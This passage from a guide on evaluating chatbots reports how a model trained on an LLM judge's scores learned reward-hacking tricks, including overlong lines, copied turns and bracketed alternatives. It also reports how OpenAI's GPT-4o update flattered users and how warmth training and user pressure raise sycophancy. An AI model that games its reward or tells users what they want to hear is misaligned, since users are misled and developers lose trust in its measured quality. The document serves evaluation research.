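A metric that fails these checks is not ready to use, but passing them is weak evidence that its scores agree with people's judgments, as the results for S-DiCoh showed.

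### What happens when a chatbot trains on a judge's scores

A chatbot trained on the scores tries many replies and learns to produce the kind that scores well, even if only because of a flaw in the metric. Checking that the metric correlates with human ratings of ordinary conversations does little to reveal this problem, because such replies may be rare there.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write the next line of conversations from DailyDialog, one of the two collections used to train FineD-Eval. The model wrote 16 candidate lines at a time, and a second copy of the same model judged each line by comparing it with what the person had written.

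The researchers considered four dimensions for the judge and checked them by having human annotators and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, score the same 50 samples.

| Dimension | Correlation between Claude Opus 4.5 and people |
|---|---|
| Intentionality | 0.34 |
| Style | 0.35 |
| Similarity in meaning | Above 0.5 |
| Completeness of information | Above 0.5 |

They trained only on similarity and completeness, where the small judge's scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. They used the small judge because training with Claude would have cost too much.

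The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could reason before answering. To check whether the lines had actually improved, two people compared 100 lines from each model with the lines from the real conversations, without knowing which was which. They could also call a tie.

| Model | Win rate against the real lines |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5% |
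| Trained on the judge's scores, with or without reasoning | 0% |
| Trained directly on the real lines | 47.25% |
| Trained to reason in ways that make the real lines more likely | 49.75% |

A perfect imitation would win about half the time, so the last two models came close. The models trained on the judge's scores became much worse than the model they started from. They wrote lines that were too long, repeated details of the conversation, asked needless questions, copied recent turns word for word or offered several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model then learned others.

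This judge had only 3 billion parameters, and the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge would probably have slowed the decline. But this judge had the real line to compare with, which a reference-free metric lacks. The training went wrong on the very two dimensions where judges agreed best with people.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions is a milder form of optimizing for the metric. If a developer tries 20 equally good prompts and runs 250 conversations with each, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 0.024 above the true average by chance alone. Scoring that prompt again on new conversations removes this advantage, but not one that comes from exploiting the metric. Detecting that requires human ratings, or at least a second metric that wasn't used in the selection.

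### Likability and flattery

Rewarding a chatbot for likability risks teaching it to agree with users, because people tend to like being agreed with. FineD-Eval builds this preference into its training pairs by treating contradiction as a sign of a dislikable conversation.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. Within three days it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One of several changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,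 OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

The automatic tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests and block releases over problems of this kind even when the numbers look good.

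The thumbs-up ratings came from real users, so a metric that predicted them perfectly would also have favored the update. Making a metric agree better with people does not solve this problem if they are asked only whether they liked the conversation.

Making a model warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style while keeping the content. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. They also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, and the accuracy of these models barely fell or even rose, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors.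 The tests covered single questions with clear answers, so the size of the effect in an ordinary chat is uncertain.

In longer conversations, flattery often appears only after some pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who pushed for agreement over five messages. A judge scored each conversation on whether the model gave in or flattered the user, and separately on whether it acknowledged the user's feelings properly. On conversations set aside for testing, the judge's kappa with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledging feelings. Between 26% and 64% of the conversations failed on sycophancy, depending on the model, and 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, so a test that stops after one reply would miss nearly all of them.

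The failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two scenarios for each slot in the benchmark and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed.

The same study gives the best argument for still measuring likability. The researchers also ran the models with a prompt that put accuracy first, and four of them with one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

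| Model | Prompt | Failed on sycophancy | Failed on acknowledging feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Both | 24.9% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Both | 8.2% | Under 2% |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy prompt and never see that the chatbot had become cold. Measuring likability as well would make this visible. The prompt for both goals avoids most of the loss of warmth, but the researchers tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

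Likability is therefore worth measuring alongside a separate score for sycophancy, and a rise in both should count against a new version. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together in training, but leave open whether that would preserve both. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training on their judge, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules.

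### What to report

Someone who publishes dialogue-level scores should give readers enough information to judge them:

- The dimensions, with the exact question for each. "Proactivity" meant different things to the students and to the baseline judge in the 2025 challenge, and nobody could have seen that from the name.
- The version of the metric. For a trained scorer this means the published weights, and for an LLM judge the model, its date, the prompt, the temperature and the number of runs. Hathidara and colleagues found that changing the judge shifted the scores and sometimes the order of similar systems, so close comparisons need a second judge.
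- The human-rated benchmark behind the metric, the chatbots in it, and the correlation within each chatbot.
- The number of conversations and of people, with a standard error for every average and a confidence interval for every difference.
- Human ratings of a sample of conversations with the new system, and with the old one if the report compares them. With 100 rated conversations, a correlation of 0.5 between metric and people has an interval from about 0.34 to 0.63. People should rate both versions over the same days, because Smith and colleagues found that average ratings varied a lot from day to day.

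For the example above, the report might give averages of 0.60 for B and 0.55 for A, each with a standard error of 0.013, and a difference of 0.05 with an interval from 0.015 to 0.085. If people then rated 100 conversations with each version and B averaged 0.04 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, the interval for that difference would run from about −0.24 to 0.32. The report could state that B scores higher on the metric, but not that people like it better.
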